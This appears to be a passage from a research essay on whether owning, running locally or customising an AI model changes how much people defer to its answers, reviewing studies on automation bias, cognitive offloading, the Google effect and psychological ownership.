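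According to the theory, people defer most when they lack expertise in the task. Ruth may know how to install a model, shrink it to fit her laptop and change its instructions, but she is still a novice about bacteria in rice, so she should defer heavily on that subject. Her long experience with the model should also make her rely on it more, at least on hard tasks. This last prediction has weaker support than the others because, in two of the most complete tests of the theory, all the participants rated the system as highly familiar, so there were no unfamiliar users for comparison.

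### Chatbots and "cognitive surrender"

Shaw and Nave argue that chatbots invite what they call cognitive surrender, in which people adopt an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny, letting it replace both their intuition and their deliberate reasoning. They tested this in three experiments with a total of 1,372 people.

Their puzzles resemble a well-known one in which a bat and a ball together cost $1.10, the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, and the task is to find the price of the ball. The answer is five cents, though ten comes to mind first.

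In the first experiment, people followed most of the chatbot's planted errors, and access to the chatbot also made them more confident. Participants with access rated their confidence at 77 out of 100, compared with 65 for those without it. Access raised average accuracy by only about 5 percentage points, from roughly 46% to 51%, because the chatbot was wrong about half the time. Confidence did not reliably fall among people who happened to receive more of the wrong answers.

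In the second experiment, 485 people could use the chatbot on every puzzle but one. Roughly half of them had only 30 seconds per puzzle. The third experiment had 450 participants. One group earned 20 cents and a ticket for a $20 lottery each time they answered correctly, and they learned immediately after each puzzle whether they had got it right. The table shows how often people solved the puzzles. Its last two columns cover only those who opened the chat at least twice.

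| Condition | Without AI | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No time limit | 46.9% | 80.0% | 20.4% |
| 30 seconds per puzzle | 32.6% | 71.3% | 12.1% |
| No pay or feedback | 42.4% | 77.2% | 26.8% |
| Pay and feedback | 64.2% | 84.8% | 40.6% |

Time pressure made people worse at the puzzles in every column, but it didn't clearly make them more deferential. Rushed participants who opened the chat followed 72.3% of its wrong answers, compared with 74.6% for unhurried participants. Rushed participants also followed fewer of the right answers, perhaps because some ran out of time, and they were less likely to solve the puzzle after rejecting a wrong answer. Across all three experiments, people who saw a wrong answer in the chat rejected it and solved the puzzle 19.7% of the time, compared with 6.2% under time pressure.

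Pay and feedback had a larger effect on deference. The group that received them rejected 42.3% of the wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the group without pay or feedback. It also followed slightly more of the right answers (92.2% against 87.6%). The difference between how often people followed right answers and wrong ones was therefore about 35 percentage points with pay and feedback, compared with about 8 without. This means people were more selective and not just warier, which is the change that people who recommend local models should hope for.

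They still followed 57.7% of the wrong answers, although the feedback had exposed the chatbot's mistakes since the first puzzle. Because the same people got both the money and the feedback, the experiment can't show which had more effect.

"Surrender" may be too strong a word in some cases. Shaw and Nave infer surrender from the final answer, so their figure of 73.2% of encounters with a wrong answer includes people who would have made the tempting error without the chatbot. The true share is probably lower. Dijkstra's questions about effort and recall would have helped show who had simply copied the answer. The experiments also covered only one sitting and one type of puzzle, and the chatbot was wrong far more often than people would expect of a current model.

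People who reported more trust in AI followed more of the wrong answers, so here a trust questionnaire did help to predict behaviour. People who scored higher on a short intelligence test, or who said they enjoyed effortful thinking, were less affected by wrong answers. These differences matter for any later comparison with owners. Hobbyists who set up models at home may well enjoy effortful thinking, and if so, they would probably do better on this test than the average ChatGPT user even if owning a model had no effect.

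### Would owning the model change the causes?

Pay and feedback reduced the share of wrong answers that people followed from 80% to about 58%. Ownership would need to have a large effect to reduce deference as much.

People defer partly because accepting an answer takes less effort than checking it, and owning the system doesn't change that. Ruth may have spent a weekend installing the model on her laptop, but she wouldn't have learned anything about rice by doing so. Looking up rice in a food-safety guide takes her the same two minutes whether the answer came from her laptop or from a data centre.

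Shaw and Nave also blame fluency, because people treat a smooth, confident answer as authoritative and examine it less. The wording depends on the model's weights and instructions, so the same open-weight model with the same instructions is just as fluent on a laptop as on a company's server. A very small model might write awkwardly enough to make Ruth more cautious, but an equally awkward hosted model would have the same effect.

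Past accuracy is harder to assess. Ruth's model file doesn't change, so its weak spots are easier to learn, but she learns only from the mistakes she discovers. Skitka's students missed many of the aid's failures even with perfect instruments in front of them, and Ruth has no such instruments. If the rice doesn't make her ill, she may count "ten days" as one more correct answer. A long run of apparently good answers makes people stop checking.

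An owner has more work than a subscriber because she has to install updates and fix whatever breaks. She rarely does those chores while reading an answer, so they probably make little difference. How much attention she can spare for the answer depends on what else is going on in the kitchen.

Ownership gives Ruth control over the settings, but Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) warn in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that automation bias can erode a user's ability to meaningfully control an AI system. Ruth could be free to change anything about her model and still let it make her decisions, because she never sees a reason to change it.

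### Nobody else to blame

If owning an AI system reduces deference to it, accountability is the most plausible reason. People often feel responsible for what they own, and there is some evidence that responsibility makes people check a system's advice.

In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick made some participants accountable to other people for their work with an automated aid. Participants who were accountable for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, showed less automation bias than those who were not accountable.

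The results for professional pilots were less straightforward. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of highly automated aircraft fly simulated flights in which they could make either kind of error. Making pilots accountable had no significant effect, perhaps because professional pilots already expect to answer for their flying. But pilots who said they *felt* accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors.

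That finding is encouraging for owners, because ownership is usually said to change how people feel. Ruth can blame the company if a hosted chatbot gives her a wrong answer, but if her own model gives the same answer, she has only herself to blame for choosing that model and writing its instructions. Knowing this might make her check. But the evidence from pilots can't show that the feeling itself helped. The researchers found the link after the experiment, and conscientious pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to double-check.

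An owner probably also has someone or something else to blame. Ruth could blame the company that trained the model, or the model itself. Some of Skitka's students reported handing responsibility to the aid even though they had no vendor to blame. MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *The Algorithm Let Them Do It; The Algorithm Helped Them Do It?* (2022) summarises research in which input from an AI reduced users' perceived responsibility for racial bias. If owners see their own decisions in the same way, they can blame the model on the laptop.

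What an owner feels responsible for also matters. In the 2000 experiment, accountability helped when people were accountable for their accuracy or their overall performance. Someone who runs her own model may instead feel responsible for keeping the server secure, the software up to date and her family's conversations private. She can take all of that seriously without feeling responsible for getting the answer about rice right.

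The participants in that experiment also had to answer to someone. At home Ruth usually doesn't, and removing the provider doesn't change that. If she plans to serve the rice to guests, she will have to answer to them, which gives her a good reason to check the advice, whether it came from her own system or a hosted chatbot.

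## Does using one's own device make borrowed knowledge feel like one's own?

An owner who feels responsible for her model's answers might check them more carefully. But she might also come to see those answers as her own knowledge, and people rarely check what they think they know. For example, she could tell a friend a month later that cooked rice keeps for ten days, without remembering that she got the figure from the model on her laptop.

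Psychologists have mostly studied how people mistake borrowed knowledge for their own by using search engines. In one experiment, researchers randomly assigned people to use their own device or a borrowed one, so it tested a form of ownership directly. But it measured how highly people rated their own minds and didn't test whether they would accept a wrong answer.

### Why people hand work to a tool

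Cognitive offloading means using a tool or physical action to reduce the mental work a task requires. Evan Risko and Sam Gilbert's review *Cognitive Offloading* (2016) gives the examples of setting a phone reminder for an appointment and tilting one's head to look at a rotated picture. Ruth offloads when she asks a model about rice instead of trying to remember what she has read.

According to the review, people offload more when a task would take a lot of mental work, and how much they offload also depends on how they rate their own ability. Neuroscience News' *Using the Outside World to Save on Brainpower* lists among the review's main points that people can misjudge their ability and may then offload too much or too little. If Ruth underrates her memory, she will look up things she already knows.

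Evidence for this part of the account is mixed. Richmond et al. (2024) found in *Individual Differences in Prospective and Retrospective Memory Offloading* that people who underrated their own memory did not offload more often than others when they had the chance.

People also misjudge how useful the tool is. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) reports three studies with a total of 2,691 people, who used a chatbot more often than people predicted they would, though it did not make them more efficient. In the third study, the researchers randomly assigned some people to work with AI and others to work alone. Those who had used AI became worse at judging how much time it saves, and then used it more. None of them owned the chatbot, but the result matters for anyone who keeps a model open all day, because using the tool more did not make people better at judging its value.

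### Remembering where to look

The best-known claim about offloading to computers is the "Google effect", the idea that people don't bother to remember what they expect to be able to look up. Betsy Sparrow, Jenny Liu and Daniel Wegner published four experiments on it in 2011.

In one experiment, students answered trivia questions and then named the colour of words. After hard questions, they were slower to name the colour of words such as "Google" and "browser", which the researchers took as a sign that the questions had made them think of the internet. In the other experiments, people typed trivia statements into a computer. They remembered the statements better if they believed the computer would erase what they typed. When the computer saved the statements, people sometimes forgot the wording but remembered the folder, according to the McGill Office for Science and Society's *Digital Amnesia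 Has Been Exaggerated*.

The colour-naming result has not held up. A large replication project, published in 2018, repeated the experiment and found no significant effect. FORRT's *Google Effects on Memory* gives p-values of 0.26 for the first round of data and 0.45 for both rounds together. Sparrow objected that the project had shown people the same words repeatedly, had made the accompanying memory task easier to ignore, and had used computer words that were current in 2006, when she ran the original. Hesselmann's *No conclusive evidence that difficult general knowledge questions cause a “Google Stroop effect”* (2020) changed the design to meet these objections. Its data, from 89 people, were about five times more likely if there was no effect than if there was one.

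The result about saved and erased statements has replicated better. Schooler and Storm (2021) reproduced it, but only among people who had first done a practice round that showed the saving worked. Sparrow's participants had no such practice, so it is unclear why later ones should need it. Still, it makes sense that people would rely on a machine to remember things after seeing it work. If so, a machine's record of working matters more than who owns it, and Ruth could see a hosted service save her files reliably as often as her laptop does.

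*Google effects on memory* (Gong and Yang, 2024) combined 35 comparisons and found a moderate average effect. But that average is weak evidence about memory because it pools tests of mental load with brain measurements and ratings of self-esteem. The individual effects ranged from −0.85 to 4.38 standard deviations.

Even if the Google effect is real, it need not do much harm. Hamilton (2020), in *The Extended Organism*, argues that the harm depends on what a person is trying to do. A phone reminder is a good way to remember a friend's birthday, but a hard drive full of bird photographs won't make anyone an expert birder. Ruth can sensibly rely on a reference for how long leftovers keep, provided she remembers that she relied on one and which one it was.

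### Taking credit for what a search found

People don't always remember whether information came from the internet or their own memory. *People mistake the internet’s knowledge for their own* (Ward, 2021) reports eight experiments with 1,917 people. *People attribute information they found online to their own memory* (Sanchez, 2022) describes each experiment.

In Ward's simplest experiment, people answered ten general-knowledge questions either on their own or with Google. The Google users got more right, but they also rated their own memory more highly. Ward then asked people to predict how they would do on a second test without Google. Those who had used Google on the first test expected to do better than those who had not, but when Ward gave people the second test, they did no better.

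In another experiment, Ward told some people who had worked without Google that they had got eight out of ten answers right, whatever their real score. Those who believed it became as confident in their memory as the Google users. So Google users seem to gain confidence because they take a good score as a sign of a good memory, even though they looked up the answers.

The experiment most relevant to deference tested whether people could remember where their answers had come from. People answered 50 questions, some using Google and others using Wikipedia. They then saw those questions mixed with 20 new ones and had to say whether each was new, answered from their own knowledge, or answered using the internet. Google users were less accurate than Wikipedia users and more often credited themselves with answers they had found online. "We're seeing that people even forget that they Googled a question,"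 Ward says in Texas McCombs' *We’re Not as Smart as Google Makes Us Think We Are*. Ward suggests that the extra text on a Wikipedia page reminds readers that they are reading somebody else's work.

Someone who forgets that she looked up a fact can't judge it by its source. If Ruth remembers that a model gave her the ten-day figure, she can reconsider it when she learns that the model is bad at food safety. But if she thinks she has always known the figure, she won't realize that she now has a reason to doubt it.

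Later studies make the effect look smaller and less general. Mattes and Pieschl (2022), in *An Alignment of Standards Enhances Metacognitive Judgment Accuracy in Explanatory Knowledge Tasks*, asked 166 people to explain things such as why Swiss cheese has holes, and had independent raters score the explanations. Before writing, people overestimated their performance by 0.60 points on a seven-point scale when they could use the internet and by 0.25 when they couldn't. The difference is small (0.19 standard deviations) and statistically significant only because the test was one-sided.

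Lew and Flanagin (2024), in *The Influence of Feeling-of-Knowing on Metacognitive Processes in the Digital Media Environment*, found that searching for answers had no general effect on how people rated their own minds. In two studies, with 249 and 268 people, participants first tried to answer trivia questions from memory. Then some searched for the answers they had missed, some were given them, and some got nothing. The three groups rated their own minds about equally.

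In the second study, people who had felt they could almost recall the missing answers rated their memory highest, whether or not they then searched for them. They expected to get 72% right on a future quiz, compared with 52% for those without that feeling. Some of them may have been right to expect a higher score, since people who know more about a subject probably have that feeling more often.

These results don't necessarily contradict Ward's. Lew and Flanagin's participants had to admit that they didn't know something before they could look it up, and in Ward's experiments confidence was lower when people wrote down an answer before searching or waited 25 seconds for the results. The illusion probably arises only when people can search quickly, without having to notice that they don't know the answer.

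Borrowed knowledge can feel like one's own even without a device. *Too humble for words* mentions research in which people rated their own ability to explain a natural phenomenon more highly after learning that experts understood it. This suggests that living in a society with experts can make people feel better informed, so they don't have to own a source to take credit for its knowledge. Ownership could still strengthen the tendency.

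### An experiment on whose device it was

Kristy Hamilton and Mike Yao tested this in an experiment published in 2018. They randomly assigned 115 students at the University of Illinois to look up the answers to ten trivia questions, such as which planet in the solar system is the densest. Twenty-seven students used their own smartphone, 29 their own laptop, 33 a laboratory smartphone and 26 a laboratory laptop.

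The students then filled in a 14-item questionnaire on cognitive self-esteem, or how highly they rated their own minds. They indicated on a scale from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with statements about thinking ("I am smart"), memory ("I am proud of my memory") and finding information ("I have a knack for tracking down information").

| Comparison | Average self-ratings | Partial eta squared |
|---|---|---|
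| Own device against laboratory device | 5.21 against 4.93 | 0.039 |
| Smartphone against laptop | 5.30 against 4.82 | 0.094 |

Ownership accounted for about 4% of the variation in students' self-ratings, leaving aside the variation due to other factors (a measure called partial eta squared). Students who used their own device rated themselves about a third of a standard deviation higher than the others, though they had not answered better. Most students got about nine questions right, and those using their own phones scored lower than either group of laptop users.

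Hamilton and Yao assigned the devices at random, so the result can't be explained by confident people preferring to use their own phones. It suggests that ownership discourages humility rather than encouraging it.

This is only one small experiment. If ownership had no effect, chance would produce a difference this large about 3.5% of the time, and a sample of 115 would detect a true effect of this size only about half the time. A larger study could easily find a smaller effect or none. The type of device also mattered more than who owned it, so switching from her phone to a laptop might make Ruth more modest about her own knowledge than switching from her own laptop to a borrowed one would.

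The experiment also can't separate ownership from familiarity. A student owns her phone and has also used it for hundreds of hours. Lew and Flanagin attribute the finding to familiarity. If they are right, a hosted chatbot that Ruth has used for two years would inflate her opinion of herself more than a model she installed yesterday.

Part of the higher self-rating may have been reasonable. Four of the 14 items concern finding information, and people probably are better at finding things on a device they know. The published comparison uses the total score, so it doesn't show how much of the difference came from ratings of memory and intelligence, which a familiar phone doesn't improve.

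The main limitation for comparing local and hosted models is that the students owned the device but not the source of the information. They all searched the same web, whether or not the phone was their own. Ruth owns her laptop whether she uses it to run a local model or to open a company's chatbot, so on this evidence the answers from either should feel equally like her own knowledge. To learn whether owning the model matters, researchers would have to keep the device the same and change only whether the model is local or hosted.

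### From search engines to chatbots

A chatbot might not produce the illusion, because people can't easily mistake a conversation for their own thinking. *Mind or Machine?* reports two experiments in which people looked things up by asking a conversational digital agent. Unlike a search engine, the agent did not raise their cognitive self-esteem. In the second experiment, an agent with humanlike features may have lowered it compared with thinking alone.

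Ruth's model answers in a chat window, so she may remember that she asked it about rice. She would find it harder to tell the model's knowledge from her own if she built the model into her note-taking program, where it could finish her sentences without her asking. Being able to make such changes is one attraction of running a model locally, but companies also sell hosted assistants that finish users' sentences.

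Chatbots can also mislead people who know where an answer came from. Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides (2026), in *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, gave 85 people two learning tasks and compared an ordinary AI assistant with three designs meant to make them think harder. People who used the ordinary assistant felt they understood the material well but learned the least. One explanation, from *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), is that people struggle to distinguish understanding an explanation from merely reading a fluent one. A person can know that the chatbot wrote the words and still credit herself with understanding them. That would fit Shaw and Nave's finding that access to a chatbot made people more confident even though the chatbot was wrong about half the time.

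The effect of an inflated opinion of oneself on deference is unclear. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* describes a study of 249 people in which those who overestimated their own competence tended to reject AI recommendations they should have accepted. If owning a model makes people think more highly of themselves, owners might follow less of its advice, both good and bad.

But that applies when a person is weighing advice she recognises as advice. If Ruth is sure of her memory when she asks the model about rice, she is more likely to stick to four days. But if she accepts "ten days" and a month later has forgotten where she heard it, the same confidence makes her defend the wrong figure. Hamilton and Yao measured neither situation, so their result doesn't show which matters more for owners.

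### When a tool counts as part of the mind

Some philosophers would say that Ward's participants were not entirely mistaken. In 1998 Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that a person's mind can include things outside the body. Their example is Otto, a man with Alzheimer's who writes what he needs to remember in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up its address there, much as other people would search their memory. Clark and Chalmers conclude that Otto believed the museum was at that address even before he opened the notebook.

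Clark and Chalmers count Otto's notebook as part of his memory only because he always carries it, can easily find things in it, and automatically accepts what he reads there. He also accepted each entry when he wrote it down, although they were less sure that this condition was necessary. Automatic acceptance matters because if Otto stopped to ask whether the notebook was trustworthy, he would be treating it as a source, like a guidebook, rather than as memory.

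*Extended Cognition and the Internet* applies the argument to the internet. If web pages can play the same role as Otto's notebook, someone with a good connection has an enormous number of beliefs that she has never thought about. If the pages are accurate, she might count as a "super-sized knower".

If Ruth's model were part of her mind, she would have believed that rice keeps for ten days before she ever asked. That seems implausible because of the condition that she must have accepted the information in the past. Ruth once read the food-safety leaflet on her fridge, and if she had copied its advice into a notebook, the note would resemble Otto's. But she had never accepted the model's claim about rice, which did not exist until she asked.

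The idea of the extended mind also makes deference harder to describe. Otto does not defer to his notebook any more than other people defer to their memories. If an assistant became part of Ruth's mind in this sense, she would no longer be deferring to it, because it would not be a separate source, but she would still believe all the same errors. Someone who says that her own model is an extension of her thinking may be right, but that would not protect her from its mistakes.

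The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen makes a similar point about trust. Besides trust as an expectation, Nguyen describes a kind in which people rely on something and stop asking whether it is reliable. A climber trusts her rope in this way when she climbs without thinking about whether it will hold. People need this attitude because they can't check everything. Nguyen thinks it is also how they make outside things part of their own agency, with the danger that they do so too quickly.

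On both views, people question a personal assistant less when it fits smoothly into their lives, and an owner can make it fit very closely. Ruth can give her model a keyboard shortcut, connect it to her files and adjust its tone until it annoys her less. Each improvement removes an occasion on which she might have stopped to think.

One reply is that people question their own memories too. Someone who can't remember locking the door goes back to check, but her memory is still part of her mind. Some philosophers who study extended knowledge, or when a person can know things by means of a tool, require that she would notice and respond if the tool went wrong. In a 2025 paper on generative AI, Clark similarly treats the skill of judging when to trust such tools as part of using them well. A well-integrated assistant could then be one that Ruth has learned to trust about grammar but doubt about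 food safety.

This is a good description of what integration should involve, but people don't seem to acquire such habits just by using their own records. In *Offloading Memory Leaves Us Vulnerable to Memory Manipulation*, people stored information externally, and researchers secretly added items to it. People rarely noticed, and they often came to "remember" the added items as if they had been there from the start. They had created the store themselves, so they had good reason to think of its contents as theirs.

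### An assistant that holds one's notes

Suppose Ruth connects her local model to ten years of household notes and asks it about rice. It might find a line she copied from the leaflet or, if there is no such line, generate "ten days" from its weights. Unless the software marks the difference, both answers will be in the same confident prose, and she could easily mistake the model's guess for something she once wrote down.

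The problem gets worse if Ruth saves the answer. The next time she asks, the model finds "cooked rice: ten days" in her notes and can accurately cite them. Her own earlier judgment now seems to support the model's mistake, and checking her notes will only reinforce it.

Running the assistant at home gives Ruth some protection. No company can alter her notes or insert a recommendation, which matters if people rarely notice insertions. She can also open the files and read them without the model. But she has to think of doing so, and no outsider added the false line about rice.

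A hosted assistant with memory could mislead her in the same way. It can store what she tells it along with its own conclusions, then present both months later as facts about her life. If she carries it everywhere on her phone and it answers instantly, it comes closer to Otto's notebook than a model on a laptop at home does. A slow local model may have an accidental advantage, since the wait gives her time to notice that she doesn't know the answer.

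Researchers could test the difference by giving two groups the same assistant and notes, with the assistant running locally for one group and on a company's server for the other. After a few weeks, they would ask participants, as Ward did, which facts they had known, which they had written down and which the assistant had supplied. If the local group more often claimed the assistant's errors as their own knowledge, local control would have made those errors harder to correct.

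## Do people rely more on an AI they can adjust, train or customise?

If Ruth runs a model herself, she can rewrite its instructions, train it on her own examples, or give it a name and a tone of voice she likes. In most experiments on adjustable systems, having some control made people more willing to use them. Changing the model might also make Ruth follow it less, because someone who adjusts a system presumably thinks it could be better. Nobody in the experiments owned the system, so they show the effects of control, and in some cases of feeling like an owner, but not what actual ownership would add.

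### Adjusting the answer

Algorithm aversion is people's reluctance to use an algorithm that forecasts better than they do. This reluctance is especially strong after they have seen the algorithm make a mistake. But Logg and colleagues found that people often prefer algorithmic advice to human advice.

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey suspected that people dislike an algorithm's rigidity as well as its errors. In their earlier research, people had thought algorithms were better at weighing information consistently, but humans were better at detecting exceptions. If people do dislike rigidity, they might accept an imperfect algorithm as long as they could step in when it seemed wrong.

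In the first of their four experiments, 288 people used nine facts about each of 20 real high-school students to estimate the student's percentile, from 1 to 100, on a standardised maths test. A statistical model used the same facts, and the researchers truthfully told participants that its estimates were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Participants could earn a bonus of up to $5 for accuracy. Before they began, most had to choose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine this bonus.

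Some participants who chose the model had to use its forecasts unchanged. Others could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, or overrule any 10 of the 20 forecasts. In the second experiment, participants ranked US states by number of departing airline passengers. The third returned to the students and tightened the limits on adjustment.

| Experiment | Chose the model when they couldn't change it | Chose the model when they could change it |
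|---|---|---|
| Students (288 people) | 32% | 76% (by up to 10 percentiles), 73% (any 10 forecasts) |
| Airline passengers (1,040 people) | 47% | 75% (by up to 5 ranks), 77% (any 10 forecasts) |
| Students, tighter limits (816 people) | 47% | 71% (by up to 10 percentiles), 71% (by up to 5), 68% (by up to 2) |

Some of this increase is reasonable. An adjustable model is never a worse choice than a fixed one, because people can leave its forecasts alone. But the option to move a forecast by two percentiles has very little value, and it still raised the share of people choosing the model by 21 percentage points. The published version of *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* concludes that people wanted some control over the outcome and cared much less about how much. On average, those who could move a forecast by 10 percentiles moved it by only 5, and those with a limit of two moved it by 1.33.

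Relying on the model generally made people more accurate, because it was better at the task than they were. The exception was the group in the airline experiment who could overrule 10 forecasts. They chose the model far more often than people who couldn't change it, but they were no more accurate, partly because some of them made large changes.

The same willingness would do harm if the model were less accurate than the people using it. In the fourth experiment, people who chose to work without the model missed by 24.5 percentiles on average. Suppose everyone would miss by that much without the model, the model misses by 17.5, and nobody adjusts it. If the share of people using the model rises from 47% to 71%, the average miss falls from 21.2 percentiles to 19.5. But if the model misses by 30 and nobody realises, the same rise in use raises the average miss from 27.1 to 28.4. Dietvorst and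 colleagues told their participants how inaccurate the model was, but Ruth has no such figure for her model's answers about food.

People in the first three experiments also chose the model before seeing any of its forecasts. Their choice is more like Ruth deciding to use her model for kitchen questions in general than believing its answer about rice.

### After people have used it

The fourth experiment tested how people feel about a model after using it. For ten forecasts, some of the 818 participants had to use the model unchanged, some could adjust it by up to 10 percentiles, and some could use it however they liked. They then learned how far off their forecasts had been and chose a method for ten more.

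Only the people who had used the model unchanged became significantly less satisfied and less confident when they saw the results, although their forecasts had been, if anything, slightly better. They were also more confident in their own forecasts than in the model's, while people who had been able to make changes were more confident in the model's. In the next round, 30% of those who had been able to make changes chose to use only the model's forecasts, compared with 12% of those who had not been able to.

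This is some evidence against the idea that control keeps people independent, because people who had practised correcting the model were more willing to stop correcting it. Boredom may explain part of the difference, though. People who couldn't change the forecasts could only look at them, and few people would choose to do that for another ten rounds.

Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, found a similar preference for adjustable predictions. They asked 280 people to predict hourly bicycle hires from the weather and the time of day. When participants could adjust the model's predictions by up to 50 bikes, 73.9% chose to use the model, compared with 51.1% when they couldn't change its predictions.

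Some participants also saw charts showing how the model used each piece of information. Of these, 63.9% chose the model, compared with 60.2% of those who saw no charts. This difference could easily be due to chance. If owners behave like these participants, being able to change a model would affect their reliance on it more than seeing how it works.

Sixty-eight participants beat the model, and 67 of them had access to its predictions. Bohlen and colleagues suggest that this access helped people find and correct the model's mistakes, but luck could explain much of the result. At most 165 participants could both see and change the predictions. If 165 could, no more than about 41% of them beat the model. Nearly half would have beaten it by nudging its predictions slightly up or down at random. People who could change the predictions freely were off by 100 bikes on average, compared with about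 80 for the model.

### Changing the system

Ruth can adjust a model's answers without owning it. If a hosted chatbot's answer is that rice keeps for ten days, she can settle on eight. Owning a model gives her more control over the system that produces the answer.

*The Challenges and Opportunities in Overcoming Algorithm Aversion in Human-AI Collaboration* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022) distinguishes outcome control, the ability to modify or appeal a model's predictions, from process control, a say in how the tool is developed. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, a later paper from the same project, tested both with online participants. It only partly confirmed the earlier finding that outcome control reduces aversion. Letting people choose the algorithm used to train the model also reduced aversion, but letting them change the model's inputs did not. Having both kinds of control did not reduce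 aversion more than having one.

Choosing a training algorithm is a little like choosing which open-weight model to download. If the result carries over, choosing a model could make Ruth more willing to use it, whether or not she chose well.

Correcting a system's mistakes may make people rely on it less. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020), in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, asked people to give feedback to a system that detected objects in images. Giving feedback lowered their trust in the system and made them think it was less accurate, even when the system improved in response.

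The same researchers expanded this experiment in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (2026). They showed 107 people 90 photographs in which a system had supposedly drawn a box around every human face. Some participants only said whether the system had got each photograph right. Others also fixed its mistakes by deleting boxes and drawing new ones. The system was right 80% of the time throughout, but people who had fixed its mistakes were more likely to think it had got worse. Telling people it was learning from their answers made no difference.

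Honeycutt and colleagues think that people remember a mistake better after spending time fixing it. But the evidence that this lowers trust is weaker than their abstract suggests, because the trust questionnaire in this experiment showed no significant difference. They also reused their 2020 data for two of the four groups, so the new result does not independently confirm the old one.

The effect did not appear when people's corrections were partly a matter of opinion. In two further experiments, with 144 online workers and 94 computer science students, a system sorted textbook passages into history and computer science and highlighted the five words that had contributed most to each decision. Some participants replaced these with words they considered more relevant, but they trusted the system about as much as people who gave no feedback. In every group, people thought the system was becoming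 more accurate, although it wasn't.

One explanation is that people felt they were repairing a faulty machine when they corrected the boxes, but teaching the system to think like them when they changed the words. The experiments can't confirm this, because the tasks also differed in other ways. If this explanation is right, the effect on Ruth depends on what she changes. Correcting her model's storage times against the leaflet on her fridge would remind her that it makes mistakes, whereas adjusting its tone wouldn't, and might even make her think its answers were improving.

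### Feeling like an owner

Changing a system can also make people feel that it belongs to them. Pierce, Kostova and Dirks, who developed the theory of psychological ownership in 2001, argued that people come to feel something is theirs by controlling it, getting to know it intimately and investing themselves in it. Ruth does all three when she changes her model's settings, learns its quirks and takes a weekend to install it.

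A related bias is the IKEA effect, people's tendency to overvalue things they have made themselves. In *Can IKEA effect promote empathy for agents?*, Tsumura and Yamada (2023) found that building a Lego robot increased people's empathy towards it. The experiment didn't measure trust. Tsumura and Yamada also describe an experiment by Sun and Sundar in which people who set up a robot themselves tended to rate it more highly. Feelings of ownership and accomplishment raised the ratings, while the trouble of setting it up lowered them, so people might like an AI model less if it is hard to install.

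Making something and owning it may also have separate effects. Tsumura and Yamada summarise research on young children in which feelings of ownership alone didn't explain why the children valued their own work more. In a study by Wald and colleagues, customising a chatbot had no direct effect on people's trust in it.

*Positive Interactions with Intelligent Technology through Psychological Ownership* studied people who had trained an AI to play Tetris. Those who became more satisfied during training also grew to trust the AI more, but the increase in trust was not correlated with how well the AI played at the end. Trust also increased more among people who preferred the AI they had trained to a ready-made one. These findings are correlational, and trust was self-reported. They still suggest that trust may be poorly calibrated, because someone who enjoyed training a poor player might trust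 it more than someone who was bored training a good player trusts theirs.

Even naming an AI may make people find it more credible. *Psychological Ownership as a Boundary Condition in AI Recommendation* (2026) reports two experiments with an imaginary shopping assistant. In the first, the 710 participants analysed rated an AI assistant 0.94 points less credible than a human one on a seven-point scale. The gap was 0.69 points among those who had named the AI.

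In the second experiment, with 766 people, some participants described the appearance, personality and name they wanted their assistant to have. They generally rated it as more credible than a standard AI. But customising the assistant made no clear difference among people who already felt strongly that it was theirs.

A name can't improve an assistant's recommendations, so any credibility it adds is unearned. But the effect of naming may be smaller than it looks. The researchers excluded 91 people from the first experiment for rushing the naming task or entering meaningless names. Only one group had that task, so the exclusions left it with its more engaged members, who might have rated any assistant more generously. Both experiments recorded what people said they would do in an imaginary shop, so they don't show whether anyone would follow a bad recommendation.

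### An agent that answers for its user

In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, Fell (2026) helped 12 people in the UK create AI agents meant to answer questions about home energy as they would. Each person filled in a survey, and a language model turned the answers into a description of that person. In an interview, they corrected the description, answered some test questions and compared their answers with the agent's. If the agent's answers were too far off, Fell updated the description and ran the test again.

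Sometimes people preferred the agent's answer to their own, and some changed their view to match. One participant opposed automated control of household appliances, but realised after reading the agent's answer that their real objection was to control by a third party. A good conversation with a friend might have led to the same realisation.

In a more worrying case, Fell asked about a cheaper tariff for people who struggle with their bills. One participant wanted the tariff to vary with the time of day, partly to discourage people from watching television all day. The agent instead stressed how hard it could be for these households to change when they used power. The participant still said the agent had "very, very cleverly captured everything that I would want".

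Ten of the 12 participants strongly agreed that their agent represented their preferences well. But when Fell asked the participants and their agents new questions separately, their answers matched in some cases and not in others. The agents tended to give stronger opinions than the participants, never chose the neutral option, and gave answers that were more like one another's than the participants' were. Whenever an agent and its user took opposite sides on slowing electric car charging during shortages of renewable power, the agent was in favour and the user against. Participants couldn't notice such patterns because each saw only one agent.

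Fell calls the process an "overtrust engine". Participants had seen their agent pass a few tests, often after a repair, and they enjoyed finding that it agreed with them. They may also have shown the IKEA effect and the Barnum effect, which is people's readiness to accept a general description as specific to them.

The study was small and had no comparison group using agents that somebody else had made, so it can't show how much building one mattered. It also can't establish exactly when an agent was wrong, because people's opinions on unfamiliar subjects aren't stable. But some participants adopted an AI's view as their own, which is closer to deference than choosing a forecasting method is. The agents ran on a hosted service, so this can happen without a local model.

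### Customising an everyday assistant

Skjuve, Larsen and colleagues (2026), in *I wanted it to feel more personal*, surveyed 169 people who had customised an AI, most of them using ChatGPT or another OpenAI service. Many said customising it gave them a greater sense of control and ownership. Several trusted the answers more because they had set the AI's tone, values or sources. One reported "accuracy rates of over 90 percent", and another compared the experience to watching one's children do well at school.

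About a quarter had customised their AI partly to make it more trustworthy, and some hoped to spend less time checking its answers. They told it, for example, to use credible sources or admit when it didn't know something. Such instructions may make an assistant more accurate, but Skjuve and colleagues didn't test whether they did. If they didn't, people who checked less would have missed more errors.

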